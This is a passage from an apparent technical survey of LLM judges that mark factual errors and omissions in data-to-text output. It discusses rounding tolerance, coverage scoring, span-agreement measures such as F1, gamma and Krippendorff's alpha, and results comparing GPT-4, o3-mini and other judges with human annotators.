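The text can give Monday's high of 10.71 °C as 11 °C, because the difference of 0.29 is within the limit of 0.5, but not as 10 °C, because that difference is 0.71. If the text gives one decimal place, the limit shrinks to 0.05, so 10.7 is acceptable and 10.8 is not. A value exactly halfway, such as 10.5, can be rounded either way. This accommodates different rounding rules, since Python rounds 10.5 to 10, while the rule most people learn at school gives 11.

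A program can usually infer the rounding unit from the position of a number's last digit, but zeros at the end are ambiguous. "20 km" could be rounded to the nearest kilometre or to the nearest ten. If the true distance is 16.7 km, "20 km" is acceptable only as a figure rounded to the nearest ten.

Other phrases need more than the basic rule:

| Record | Text | Assessment | Can code check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
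| 10.71 °C | "about 10°C" | Breaks the rule, but many readers would accept it | Only with an agreed limit for "about" |
| 10.71 °C | "over 10°C" | Correct, although 10 breaks the rule | Yes, as a comparison |
| 10.71 °C | "nearly 11°C" | Correct | Yes, if it also checks that the value is below 11 |
| 11.20 °C | "nearly 11°C" | Wrong, although 11 obeys the rule | Yes, with the same check |
| 6.24 m/s | "14 mph" | Correct | Yes, by converting before rounding |
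| 1.4 mm on each of two days | "1 mm each day, 3 mm in total" | Correct, although 1 + 1 is 2 | Yes, by adding before rounding |
| 0.31 mm | "0 mm of rain" | Obeys the rule, but suggests a dry day | Only with a special rule for zero |

The word "about" is hard to check because the acceptable difference depends on the quantity. A limit of 10% might suit distances, but it makes little sense for temperatures in Celsius, where it would allow a difference of 2 degrees at 20 °C and almost none near freezing.

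Rounding a value before converting its units can make the result less accurate. A wind speed of 6.24 m/s is 13.96 mph, which rounds to 14. Someone who first rounds it to 6 m/s gets 13.4 mph and writes 13, which is almost one mile per hour too low. Code is better than a language model for such conversions. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, used an LLM to compare answers drawn from different texts. They gave it a software library for comparing quantities in different units because the model did this poorly on its own.

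Rounding also affects totals. Each rounded value can be off by half a unit, so the sum of five daily rainfalls rounded to the nearest millimetre can be off by as much as 2.5 mm. A program should therefore add up the original values, and should not flag a total just because it differs from the sum of the numbers in the text.

All these checks depend on matching each number in the text to the right value in the record. One forecast in Song and colleagues' paper, for Goulding in the United States, gives 4 January a temperature of 7.46 °C with overcast clouds. The record lists that temperature and sky for 18:00 on 3 January. A program that only looked for 7.46 somewhere in the record would accept the sentence. One solution would be to have the judge identify the field it is comparing and leave the arithmetic to code.

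### How well the instructions work

Judges flag some harmless differences despite their instructions. Kasner and colleagues checked a sample of marks by hand and found that judges had labelled slight numerical variations, such as rounded values, as misleading. The hint on rounding covers only weather forecasts, so some of these marks may come from phone descriptions or football reports. Judges also flagged remarks such as "long-lasting usage" as factual errors, although the researchers had told them to ignore subjective statements. The researchers think more descriptive guidelines or additional examples could fix these mistakes.

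The prompt comparison does not show what effect the rounding hint has, and none of the three studies tested the omissions note separately.

Two judges can also interpret the same instructions differently. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt, which asked them not to be too strict. GPT-5.1 found errors in 8% of one large model's descriptions of Wikidata entities, and Gemini found errors in 27%. A general request for tolerance therefore does not set a common standard, though these figures do not show which judge was right.

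A study of hotel descriptions suggests that asking for tolerance can backfire. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) examines "highlights", short LLM-written summaries of what makes a hotel distinctive, which the travel company trivago uses to help people choose. The source is prose rather than a table, so the results may not fully apply to data-to-text generation. Highlights are also meant to be positive, and the researchers did not count phrases such as "a local gem" as errors, even when nothing in the description supported them.

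Such phrases were hard to define precisely. The guidelines for annotators treat quietness as not checkable if the description does not mention it, although quietness is subjective too. They also raise the question of whether an attraction 10 km away is "close". A 15-minute drive counts as not checkable when the description gives only the distance, because the speed is unknown.

The researchers recruited 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in 496 pairs of descriptions and highlights, with two people for each pair. All were native English speakers from the United Kingdom or the United States. Each person worked on eight pairs and two attention checks with obvious errors, such as a view of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% passed, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing.

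Experts at the company then examined 20 marks for each type of error and found that slightly more than half were on text that contained no error. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that people marked statements as errors when they could not quickly find the matching passage, although the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

GPT-4o marked even more, reporting 556 errors compared with 320 and 315 in the two sets of human annotations, and it often gave nonsensical reasons. Gemma 3 reported 178, and o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate. Schmidtová and colleagues then made the prompt more lenient and added an example of a correct highlight, but the judges marked more errors than before. The researchers give no figures for the increase, and because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one caused it.

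They also measured agreement with hard F1, the category-sensitive score from the prompt comparison:

| Comparison | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of human annotations | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o and the first set | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o and the second set | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On longer descriptions, people agreed with each other about twice as much as GPT-4o agreed with them. On shorter ones, GPT-4o agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other, or slightly more. These scores are a poor measure of the quality of GPT-4o's marks because so many of the human marks were wrong. The number of errors GPT-4o reported and the poor reasons it gave are better evidence that it was too strict.

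Overly strict marking gives reviewers more marks to check. In a sample of 60 marks made by people, Schmidtová and colleagues found that 32 pointed to no error. Another 13 pointed to errors that customers were unlikely to complain about, 13 to errors that might lead to complaints, and only two to errors that might lead to demands for compensation or seriously harm the company's reputation.

### A separate judge for coverage

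If a judge ignores omissions, a generator can reduce its error count by writing less. "Here is the weather for Monday and Tuesday" contains no errors but is useless as a forecast. Song and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to measure coverage, the share of the important information that a text expresses. They wanted to check that their small models had not become more accurate simply by leaving out difficult content.

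The judge's prompt includes instructions to ignore fluency and style and not to reward length. It also defines what is important in each domain. For Wikidata entities, every fact in the record is important. An ice hockey report should cover the teams, the score and the key events, and a weather forecast should cover the place, the period and the main conditions, extremes and trends. A description of a long series of numbers should cover the topic and the notable patterns, but need not include every row.

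The judge gives a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Important content covered |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 90–100% |
| 4 | About 70–90% |
| 3 | About 40–70% |
| 2 | About 10–40% |
| 1 | Less than 10% |

It also estimates the share as a number between 0 and 1 and lists up to three of the most important missing points, labelling each as absent or partial. The score comes before the list, so the list cannot guide the score the way a reason can guide an error annotation. This probably matters less with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before they answer.

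In the running example, the weather text's score depends on which values count as important. The record contains six values, counting "none" for Tuesday's rain. The text correctly conveys three of them: Monday's high, Monday's rain and Tuesday's dry weather. If all six matter equally, coverage is 50% and the score is 3. If wind and pressure are unimportant, coverage is three of four, or 75%, and the score is 4. The prompt also does not specify whether "warmer" covers Tuesday's temperature. The text mentions the temperature but gets it wrong, and neither "absent" nor "partial" describes that well.

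Song and colleagues compared the two judges on 1,976 texts by four systems. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For the scores from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.732 over all the texts, but it varied widely between domains:

| Domain | Alpha for individual texts |
|---|---|
| Wikidata entities | 0.744 |
| Phones | 0.617 |
| Health statistics | 0.525 |
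| Weather | 0.373 |
| Ice hockey | 0.283 |

The overall figure is higher than four of the five domain figures because it also reflects differences between domains. For example, both judges consider descriptions of Wikidata entities more complete than weather forecasts, and this counts as agreement even if they disagree about which forecasts are better. The domain figures are therefore more useful for scoring individual texts.

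A hockey report from the study suggests why agreement is so low in that domain. It gives the teams, the season, the starting time and the final score, a 2–1 win for Severstal Cherepovets over Sibir Novosibirsk. It leaves out the scores by period, which show that the game was level until Severstal scored in the third. Judges might disagree about whether that goal is a key event or the final score is enough.

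The judges agreed much better on averages. Song and colleagues found a correlation of 0.959 between the judges' average scores for the four systems in all five domains, where 1 would mean that the averages rose and fell exactly together. The coverage judge is therefore better suited to comparing generators than to deciding whether a particular match report is complete. However, no people rated coverage in the study, so both judges could be wrong in the same way about what is important.

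### Accuracy without coverage

Song and colleagues also show how misleading an error count can be without a coverage score. They trained three copies of a large model, Qwen3-32B, each on a different collection of data and texts. WebNLG contains human-written descriptions of facts from 16 categories, while E2E covers only restaurants. KELM-Q1 contains automatically written texts based on Wikidata. They then tested the models on the new domains, and GPT-5.1 judged both errors and coverage.

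| Training data | Ice hockey: errors per text | Ice hockey: coverage | Phones: errors per text | Phones: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 0.02 | 3.99 | 0.65 | 3.23 |
| E2E | 0.00 | 2.56 | 0.39 | 2.43 |
| KELM-Q1 | 0.39 | 2.93 | 1.86 | 2.21 |

Counting only errors favours the E2E model on hockey, where its 100 reports contained none and the WebNLG model's contained two. But the E2E model left out much more of the important content, with an average coverage score of 2.56 against 3.99 for the WebNLG model. Song and colleagues suggest that training on the short restaurant descriptions in E2E may have made the model write cautiously. Lower coverage did not always mean fewer errors. On weather, the E2E model also had lower coverage than the WebNLG model, but it made about twice as many errors.

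Text length is a simpler check because it needs no second judge. After training on WebNLG, the same model's hockey reports fell from an average of 75 tokens and 0.63 errors to 40 tokens and 0.02 errors. Errors per 100 tokens fell from 0.84 to 0.05, so the shorter reports explain only a small part of the improvement. However, length doesn't show whether a text contains the right information, and a long, repetitive text can cover very little.

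### Other measures of omission

Dejl and colleagues measure omissions by listing facts individually instead of asking for an overall score. They collect the relevant facts from a set of source texts, divide them into those an answer covers and those it lacks, and calculate

coverage = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

They tried three ways of producing the two lists, one of covered facts and one of missing facts. The first breaks the answer and the sources into single statements, removes the irrelevant ones, and uses an LLM to decide which statements follow from which. A fact counts as covered if it follows from something in the answer. The second generates questions from the texts, answers them once from the sources and once from the answer under evaluation, and compares the results. The third gives an LLM all the material and asks for both lists.

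The simple method was surprisingly effective in the experiments, although it was less robust and gave less detailed results. It also needs much less computation than comparing statements, which takes 2*RC* + *C*(*C* − 1) comparisons for *R* statements in the answer and *C* in the sources. For example, five statements in the answer and 50 in the sources require 2,950 comparisons.

The researchers tested these methods on answers to questions whose sources contradicted each other, not on data-to-text generation. A structured record would make part of the task easier because its fields already separate the facts, but deciding which fields are relevant would still be difficult. Rounding would also cause a new problem. "About 11°C" does not imply 10.71 °C, because it could also describe 10.9 °C. A strict test would therefore count Monday's high as missing from the weather text, unless the developer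 rounded the values in the record first.

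## How agreement is measured

Researchers assess an LLM judge by comparing its annotations with a person's, and the result depends heavily on the measure they choose. Suppose a person marks "warmer" in the weather text as a contradiction, while the judge follows the 2025 instruction to mark the whole fact and marks "Tuesday will be warmer". Both have found the same error, but common formulas give agreement scores for this text ranging from 0 to 0.46.

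### Why Cohen's kappa does not fit

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure for two annotators who sort the same items into categories. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. For example, if two people each label 10 of 100 emails as spam, they would agree on 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67.

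Unlike people sorting emails, annotators marking error spans have no fixed list of items to judge. The weather text has 20 words and therefore 210 continuous stretches of one or more words, and no annotator considers each of these and rejects all but one or two. Kappa requires the number of items that both annotators rejected. *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) points out that this number is not well defined when people select stretches of text. Kasner and colleagues rule out kappa for a similar reason. *BAIT* (2026), a study of wording in news articles that may bias readers, uses kappa only to measure agreement on whether a type of wording occurs anywhere in an article. Kappa works there because articles are fixed items.

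One way to measure agreement is to treat every word as an item, as *MockConf* (2025) does for transcripts of student interpreters. In the weather text, the person and the judge agree on 17 of the 20 words. Chance agreement is 77%, so kappa is 0.35. But this method counts marking a four-word phrase as four decisions when the annotator made only one, so annotators' habits have a large effect on the result. One *MockConf* annotator marked spans nearly twice as long as the others did, and every extra word counts as a disagreement.

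Text length also affects measured agreement. If the same two marks were in a text of 100 words, the annotators would agree on 97% of the words and kappa would be 0.39. As the number of unmarked words grows, kappa approaches the F1 score over words, which is 0.40 regardless of how many words are unmarked.

### Precision, recall and F1

To calculate precision and recall for spans, researchers must decide how much a partial overlap counts. James describes the strict version, in which only exact matches count, so the pair "warmer" and "Tuesday will be warmer" scores 0.

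Kasner and colleagues instead use a method from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019). Propaganda techniques can occupy a single word or several sentences, so that study gives partial credit for each character in common. Let *j* be a span from the judge and *p* the person's span that matches it:

- precision = the average of |*j* ∩ *p*| / |*j*| over the judge's spans
- recall = the average of |*j* ∩ *p*| / |*p*| over the person's spans
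- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here |*j*| and |*p*| are lengths in characters, and |*j* ∩ *p*| is the number of characters the two spans share. A span without a match contributes 0.

"Warmer" has 6 characters and "Tuesday will be warmer" has 22, so precision is 6/22 and recall is 6/6. The first row of the table shows this result, and the other rows show the results for different annotations.

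| Person marks | Judge marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warmer" | "Tuesday will be warmer" | 0.27 | 1 | 0.43 |
| "warmer" and "flooding easing in the city" | "Tuesday will be warmer" | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| "warmer" | "warmer" and "about 11°C" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The judge made only one report and it was correct, but its precision is 0.27, which could be misread as meaning that about three quarters of its reports were false alarms. In the last row, the judge wrongly flags the rounded temperature but still gets a higher F1, because its other span is the same length as the person's.

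The difference in length is usually smaller than this. In the 2025 data-to-text study, the crowdworkers' spans averaged 50 characters, and the six judges' spans averaged between 54 and 66. If a 66-character span fully contains a 50-character one, F1 is 0.86. Individual spans can differ more than the averages do, but length alone is unlikely to lower a score to 0.2 or 0.3.

All these figures are for the case where the person and the judge chose the same category. If the judge had called "warmer" misleading, hard F1 would be 0, while soft F1, which ignores categories, would still be 0.43. Kasner and colleagues report the gap between the two, which shows how much of the disagreement is about categories. The emotion study uses "soft F1" differently, to mean partial credit for overlap, regardless of how categories are treated.

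Two other choices affect the score:

- **Weighting.** *BAIT* puts all the marked words together and calculates F1 as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number each annotator marked. For the second row of the table, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.35, because the missed flooding phrase has five words and "warmer" has one. The method of Kasner and colleagues gives every error the same weight.
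- **Matching.** If one span can match several others, a judge that marks the entire weather text as a single error gets a soft F1 of 0.46 against a person who marked both errors. That beats the 0.35 for correctly finding one of them. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) pairs each span with at most one other, using an algorithm that finds the pairs with the greatest total similarity. With one-to-one pairs, marking the entire text scores only 0.33.

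F1 stays the same if the person and the judge swap places, because the swap only exchanges precision and recall. Researchers can therefore also use it to compare two people without treating either as correct. This matters because, as James notes, F1 has no standard scale on which a particular value counts as good. A judge's F1 of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing the F1 between two careful people, calculated the same way on the same texts.

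### Gamma

F1 gives no credit for a near miss. If a person marks "flooding" and the judge marks "easing in the city", the spans share no characters and F1 is 0, although both annotators object to the same claim. F1 also makes no correction for overlaps that occur by chance. Kasner and colleagues therefore also report gamma, a measure that Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015. *Seshat* (2020), which describes a tool for annotating audio recordings, sets out the calculation:

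1. The program pairs the spans of one annotator with those of the other.
2. It measures how much the two spans in each pair differ in position and category, and combines these differences into a total called the disorder. It uses the pairing with the lowest disorder.
3. To estimate the disorder that chance would produce, it cuts an annotated text at a random position and swaps the two parts. This moves the marks to new places.
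4. It calculates γ = 1 − (observed disorder / expected disorder).

If the observed disorder is a quarter of what chance would produce, gamma is 0.75. If the two are equal, gamma is 0. If the observed disorder is twice what chance would produce, gamma is −1, and it can go lower without limit.

Gamma is still based on position. In the sentence about Lou Williams, one annotator might mark the name and another the numbers. These marks are farther apart relative to their length, so gamma may give them little or no credit. James also describes the measure as computationally intensive and conceptually complex, and it has no standard scale either.

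### Texts that one side leaves clean

Gamma is undefined if either annotator marks nothing, so researchers have to skip those texts. F1 gives no reward when both the person and the judge correctly leave a text unmarked. Such texts are common: the crowdworkers in the 2025 study found no errors in 28.8% of theirs. Kasner and colleagues therefore introduced a separate score for texts that at least one side leaves clean:

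S∅ = 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of errors the other side marked. Suppose the weather text said "cooler" and did not mention flooding, so there were no errors to mark. A judge that marked nothing would score 1. The overzealous judge from the running example, with its three false alarms, would score 0.25.

The score penalizes false alarms and missed errors equally. If the judge marks two errors in a text where the person marked none, it scores 0.33, and it gets the same score if it misses both errors the person marked.

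Averages of S∅ are also hard to compare because they cover different texts for different judges. A judge that never marked anything would receive a score for every text. It would get 1 for the 28.8% of texts in which the crowdworkers marked no errors. They marked an average of about 3.5 errors in each of the others, so the judge's overall average would be at least 0.45. Two of the six real judges scored lower. S∅ is therefore useful only alongside F1, on which a judge that marks nothing gets 0.

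### Correlation

The Pearson correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For the person's numbers *x* and the judge's numbers *y*, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The studies calculate it at several levels:

| Level | One data point | Numbers compared |
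|---|---|---|
| Word | A word in a text | 1 if the annotator marked it, otherwise 0 |
| Text | A generated text | Number of errors marked |
| Domain or system | All the texts from a domain or a generator | Average number of errors per text |

When one annotator marks "warmer" in the weather text and the other marks "Tuesday will be warmer", the word-level correlation *r* is 0.46. At the text level, each annotator has marked one error, so their counts are equal despite the different span lengths. But the counts would also be equal if the judge had missed "warmer" and wrongly marked "about 11°C". Kasner and colleagues therefore use the correlation of counts only as a sanity check, to find annotators who skip texts or mark far too much in some of them.

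Correlation also does not show whether one side consistently marks more errors than the other. If a person finds 1, 2 and 3 errors in three texts and the judge reports 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge reported two extra errors each time. A constant excess like this does not change how generators are ranked, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how many errors a forecast contains.

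### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha does take such an offset into account. James gives it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For categories, the disagreement between two labels is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. For numbers, it is usually the squared difference, so 1 and 5 count as a much larger disagreement than 1 and 2.

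In the example with three texts, the two counts for each text differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 2², or 4. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over every possible pair of the six counts (1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5), which is also 4. Alpha is therefore 0, although the correlation is 1.

Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing annotations. Song and colleagues use it to compare their three annotators, applying the category version to tokens and the squared-difference version to error counts. The token version has the same difficulty with span boundaries as kappa, as in their example where one annotator marks "5000 mAh" and another marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". The legal study uses a variant called unitized alpha, which compares how two annotators divide the whole sequence of characters into marked and unmarked stretches.

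### Why correlation rises with aggregation

Correlations between judges and people are usually much higher for averages than for individual words. Kasner and Dušek found correlations between GPT-4 and crowdworkers of 0.26 over words, 0.52 over texts and 0.93 over domain averages. The higher correlations for averages are only partly evidence that the judge is good.

The first is that random disagreements cancel out. A judge may overlook an error in one forecast and raise a false alarm in the next, which leaves its average unchanged. A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Assume that the person's and the judge's counts for a text both equal the generator's typical number of errors plus independent random deviations. If *V* is the variance between generators and *N* the variance of the deviations, the correlation between averages over *n* texts is

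*r* = *V* / (*V* + *N*/*n*)

When the deviations have four times the variance of the differences between generators, the correlation is 0.20 for single texts, 0.75 for averages over 12 texts and 0.96 for averages over 100. Averaging does not make the judge better at finding a particular error, but the correlation for averages is the relevant one for someone who only wants to compare generators.

The second reason is differences between domains, which also raised the overall alpha for coverage. Both the crowdworkers and GPT-4 found the most errors in weather forecasts, for instance. Even a measure that never looks at the data can pick up such a difference, and text length is an example. Kasner and Dušek published average error counts and lengths for 20 combinations of generator and domain. Their figures give these correlations with the crowdworkers' error counts:

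| Compared with the crowdworkers' counts | All five domains | Without weather |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's error counts | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Average text length | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Counting tokens, which involves no fact-checking, gives a correlation of 0.73. Most of this correlation comes from the weather domain, which also accounts for some of GPT-4's 0.93. GPT-4 does much better than text length in the other four domains, so its counts do contain information about errors.

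Song and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating correlations separately within each domain, so they compare weather forecasts only with other weather forecasts. This leaves fewer data points. They could compare their two LLM judges with each other on 14 systems, but people annotated the output of only four.

### What four systems can prove

With so few data points, a high correlation can easily be chance. The usual test assumes that the two sets of averages are unrelated and follow normal distributions. The probability density of *r* for *n* systems is then proportional to

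(1 − *r*²)^((*n* − 4)/2)

For four systems the exponent is 0, so every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The two-sided *p*-value, the probability of a correlation at least this far from 0 in either direction, is therefore 1 − |*r*|. The highest correlation that Song and colleagues found between GPT-5.1 and people for total errors in any domain was 0.94, which has a *p*-value of 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

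The correlation needed to reach that threshold falls quickly as the number of systems grows:

| Systems | Correlation needed for *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

More texts per system make each average more reliable, but they do not add data points to the correlation. James recommends reporting a confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given the data. For a correlation of 0.94 over four systems, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.22 to almost 1, so the data are compatible with both no agreement and near-perfect agreement.

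A correlation that passes the test can still be misleading if one system is much worse than the rest. Take four generators with these average error counts:

| Generator | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The correlation is 0.996 (*p* = 0.004), but the *p*-value depends on the distributions being normal, which an outlier like D makes doubtful. Nearly all of the correlation comes from D, which the judge and the person both rated as bad. The judge ranks the other three in the opposite order from the person, so a developer who relied on it would choose C, which the person ranked third.

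## How far judges agree with people

Judges and people largely agree on which generators and domains produce the most errors. They agree much less on which words are wrong, but people also disagree with each other about that.

### GPT-4 in 2024

Kasner and Dušek compared the marks of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of crowdworkers on all 2,000 texts. A second crowdworker annotated 100 of the texts. To check that GPT-4 was the best choice, they also tried a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in April 2024. The table shows how well each model's marks correlated with the crowdworkers'.

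| Annotator | Words | Texts | Domain averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Second crowdworker | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Kasner and Dušek treated each error category separately, so a judge got no credit for marking the right word with the wrong category.

The second crowdworker agreed with the first more than GPT-4 did when agreement was measured word by word. When it was measured text by text, there was almost no difference, but 100 texts are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the crowdworkers' text-level agreement of 0.53 runs from about 0.37 to 0.66.

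Domain averages make GPT-4 seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other, because GPT-4's averages cover more texts. There are 20 combinations of generator and domain. GPT-4's averages cover 100 texts each, while the second crowdworkers' cover about five each if their 100 texts were spread evenly. The formula for averages from the previous section turns a correlation of 0.53 over single texts into 0.85 over averages of five, which is the figure Kasner and Dušek found. For GPT-4, it turns 0.52 over single texts into 0.99 over averages of 100, but the actual figure was 0.93. The formula is a simplification, but this gap suggests that GPT-4 and the crowdworkers differed in some systematic way that more texts would not remove.

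A judge's averages can correlate highly with people's even when the two disagree about individual words. Llama 3 was almost as good as GPT-4 at telling which domains had many errors, but its marks on individual words were almost unrelated to the crowdworkers'.

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers each marked about 21% of all words. They gave the same category to 6.3% of all words, so about three in ten of the words marked by one had a matching mark from the other. Two annotators who marked words at random, using each category equally often, would have agreed on about 1.8% of the words. The agreement is clearly better than chance, but someone correcting a forecast with GPT-4's marks would often have changed different words from someone using a crowdworker's.

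For comparing generators, the choice between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers made little difference. Both put the four generators in the same order:

| Generator | Errors per text, crowdworkers | Errors per text, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.39 | 2.42 |
| Zephyr | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| Llama 2 | 3.18 | 3.90 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.12 |

GPT-4 counted more errors than the crowdworkers did for every generator, and the gap was largest for the best one. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would have picked the same generator as the crowdworkers, but would have put its error count 74% higher.

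### Six judges in 2025

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared six newer judges with crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task. For each of the 1,200 texts, the first crowdworker's marks served as the reference. The table gives the date of each model or version, three measures of agreement on the marks, and the correlation between error counts per text.

| Judge | Date | Hard F1 | Soft F1 | Gamma | Correlation of counts |
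|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | January 2025 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | January 2025 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

o3-mini had the highest hard F1, with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.29. Reasoning models generally did better than comparable models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 beat Llama 3.3, the model it is based on, and o3-mini beat GPT-4o at about half the price per token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used here without reasoning, was the exception and came second.

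The human benchmark is the agreement between crowdworkers on the 475 texts that two of them annotated. According to Kasner and colleagues, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly matched or exceeded it. The paper shows the benchmark only as a line in a chart, without a number, so it is hard to say by how much the models exceeded it.

*Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, an earlier version of the paper, described the agreement in its abstract as "comparable to human annotators", while later versions call it "only moderate". Both descriptions fit the data, because an F1 of 0.33 is not high, but a second crowdworker would not have done better.

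Agreement depended heavily on the domain. The table gives the range across the six judges.

| Domain | Hard F1 | Correlation of counts |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.29–0.42 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Weather | 0.12–0.31 | 0.21–0.55 |
| Phones | 0.09–0.16 | 0.13–0.23 |

On phones, even the number of errors the judges marked hardly correlated with the number the crowdworkers marked. The crowdworkers marked an average of 2.0 errors per phone description, while o3-mini marked 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 0.5. The crowdworkers may have marked harmless statements, or the judges may have missed real errors. The overall F1 depends heavily on the football results, so it may be a poor guide for a developer who wants to check product descriptions.

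Correlations with people's error counts can be safely compared only between judges tested on the same texts. GPT-4o's counts correlated with people's at 0.35 and the older GPT-4's at 0.52, but the two studies used different texts. The 2024 collection, used to test GPT-4, had five domains with very different error rates, from about one error per text for Wikidata entities to more than eight for weather, and such differences raise the correlation. The 2025 collection, used to test GPT-4o, had three domains, in which crowdworkers found an average of 2.0 to 2.8 errors per text.

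### Translation and propaganda

The same six judges also looked for errors in 2,854 translations that professional translators had annotated. Hard F1 was between 0.16 and 0.26, lower than the best scores on data-to-text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 0.26, and o3-mini came fourth with 0.16. A judge that does well on one kind of text may therefore be a poor choice for another, even when both tasks involve comparing a text with a source. Kasner and colleagues did not set a human benchmark for translation because too few texts had two annotators, and agreement between those annotators varied a lot between languages.

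Experts annotated a benchmark of propaganda techniques in news articles. They reached a gamma of 0.31 with each other before discussing their differences, and the best judge reached 0.20. This task is quite different from data-to-text because it has 18 categories and no source to check the text against, but the result suggests that matching crowdworkers is easier than matching experts.

### Ratings in the GEM shared task

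In the studies above, judges mark errors. A simpler approach is to have them rate the whole text. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' ratings with people's, giving both the same instructions. GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) is an initiative that studies how to evaluate generated text.

The systems in the shared task had to describe two to seven facts from either the knowledge base DBpedia or Wikidata. The organisers prepared three versions of each set of inputs. In the factual version, for example, Barack Obama was born in 1961. The counterfactual version swapped in another entity of the same kind, so that Lady Gaga was born in 1961, and the fictional version had the invented Wonyer Lator born in 4397. Remembering real birth dates from training doesn't help a model with the last two versions, and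 might mislead it.

At least two crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria: whether it contains all the information in the data, whether it contains only that information, grammar, and fluency. Four language models also gave ratings as judges: GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, and o3-mini and a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, both from January 2025. Sedoc and colleagues averaged the four judges' scores.

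They found that judges and people usually ranked the systems similarly, but that the judges gave higher scores. The averages they published for English, which combine the three versions of the data, allow a closer look:

| Criterion | Data | Systems | Average, people | Average, judges | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only information from the data | DBpedia | 7 | 5.23 | 6.71 | 0.90 |
| Only information from the data | Wikidata | 6 | 5.06 | 6.53 | 0.84 |
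| All information from the data | DBpedia | 7 | 5.30 | 6.39 | 0.93 |
| All information from the data | Wikidata | 6 | 5.27 | 6.37 | 0.91 |

Correlations this high are unlikely to be chance, since the thresholds are 0.81 for six systems and 0.75 for seven. However, the judges used only the top of the scale. When they rated whether the Wikidata texts added information, they ranked all six systems in the same order as people did, but the five best systems were within 0.29 points of each other, compared with 1.32 points in the human ratings. Differences that small can easily disappear with fewer texts, and a developer who saw scores of 6.57 and 6.86 might conclude that both systems were nearly perfect.

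The judges' higher scores may be right. One of the systems, RDFpyrealb, uses only hand-written rules, so it should state exactly what the data contain unless the rules have a bug. On the DBpedia inputs, the judges gave it 6.82 for adding nothing and 6.81 for leaving nothing out, while people gave it 5.47 and 5.72. People also gave it the lowest ratings of all the systems for grammar and fluency. They may have marked it down for accuracy because it read badly, in which case the judges' scores were more accurate.

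### GPT-5.1 in 2026

Song and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with three researchers who annotated 240 texts by four systems. They report a correlation between the systems' average error counts for each domain. They also published the total number of errors that the model and the researchers each marked in these texts.

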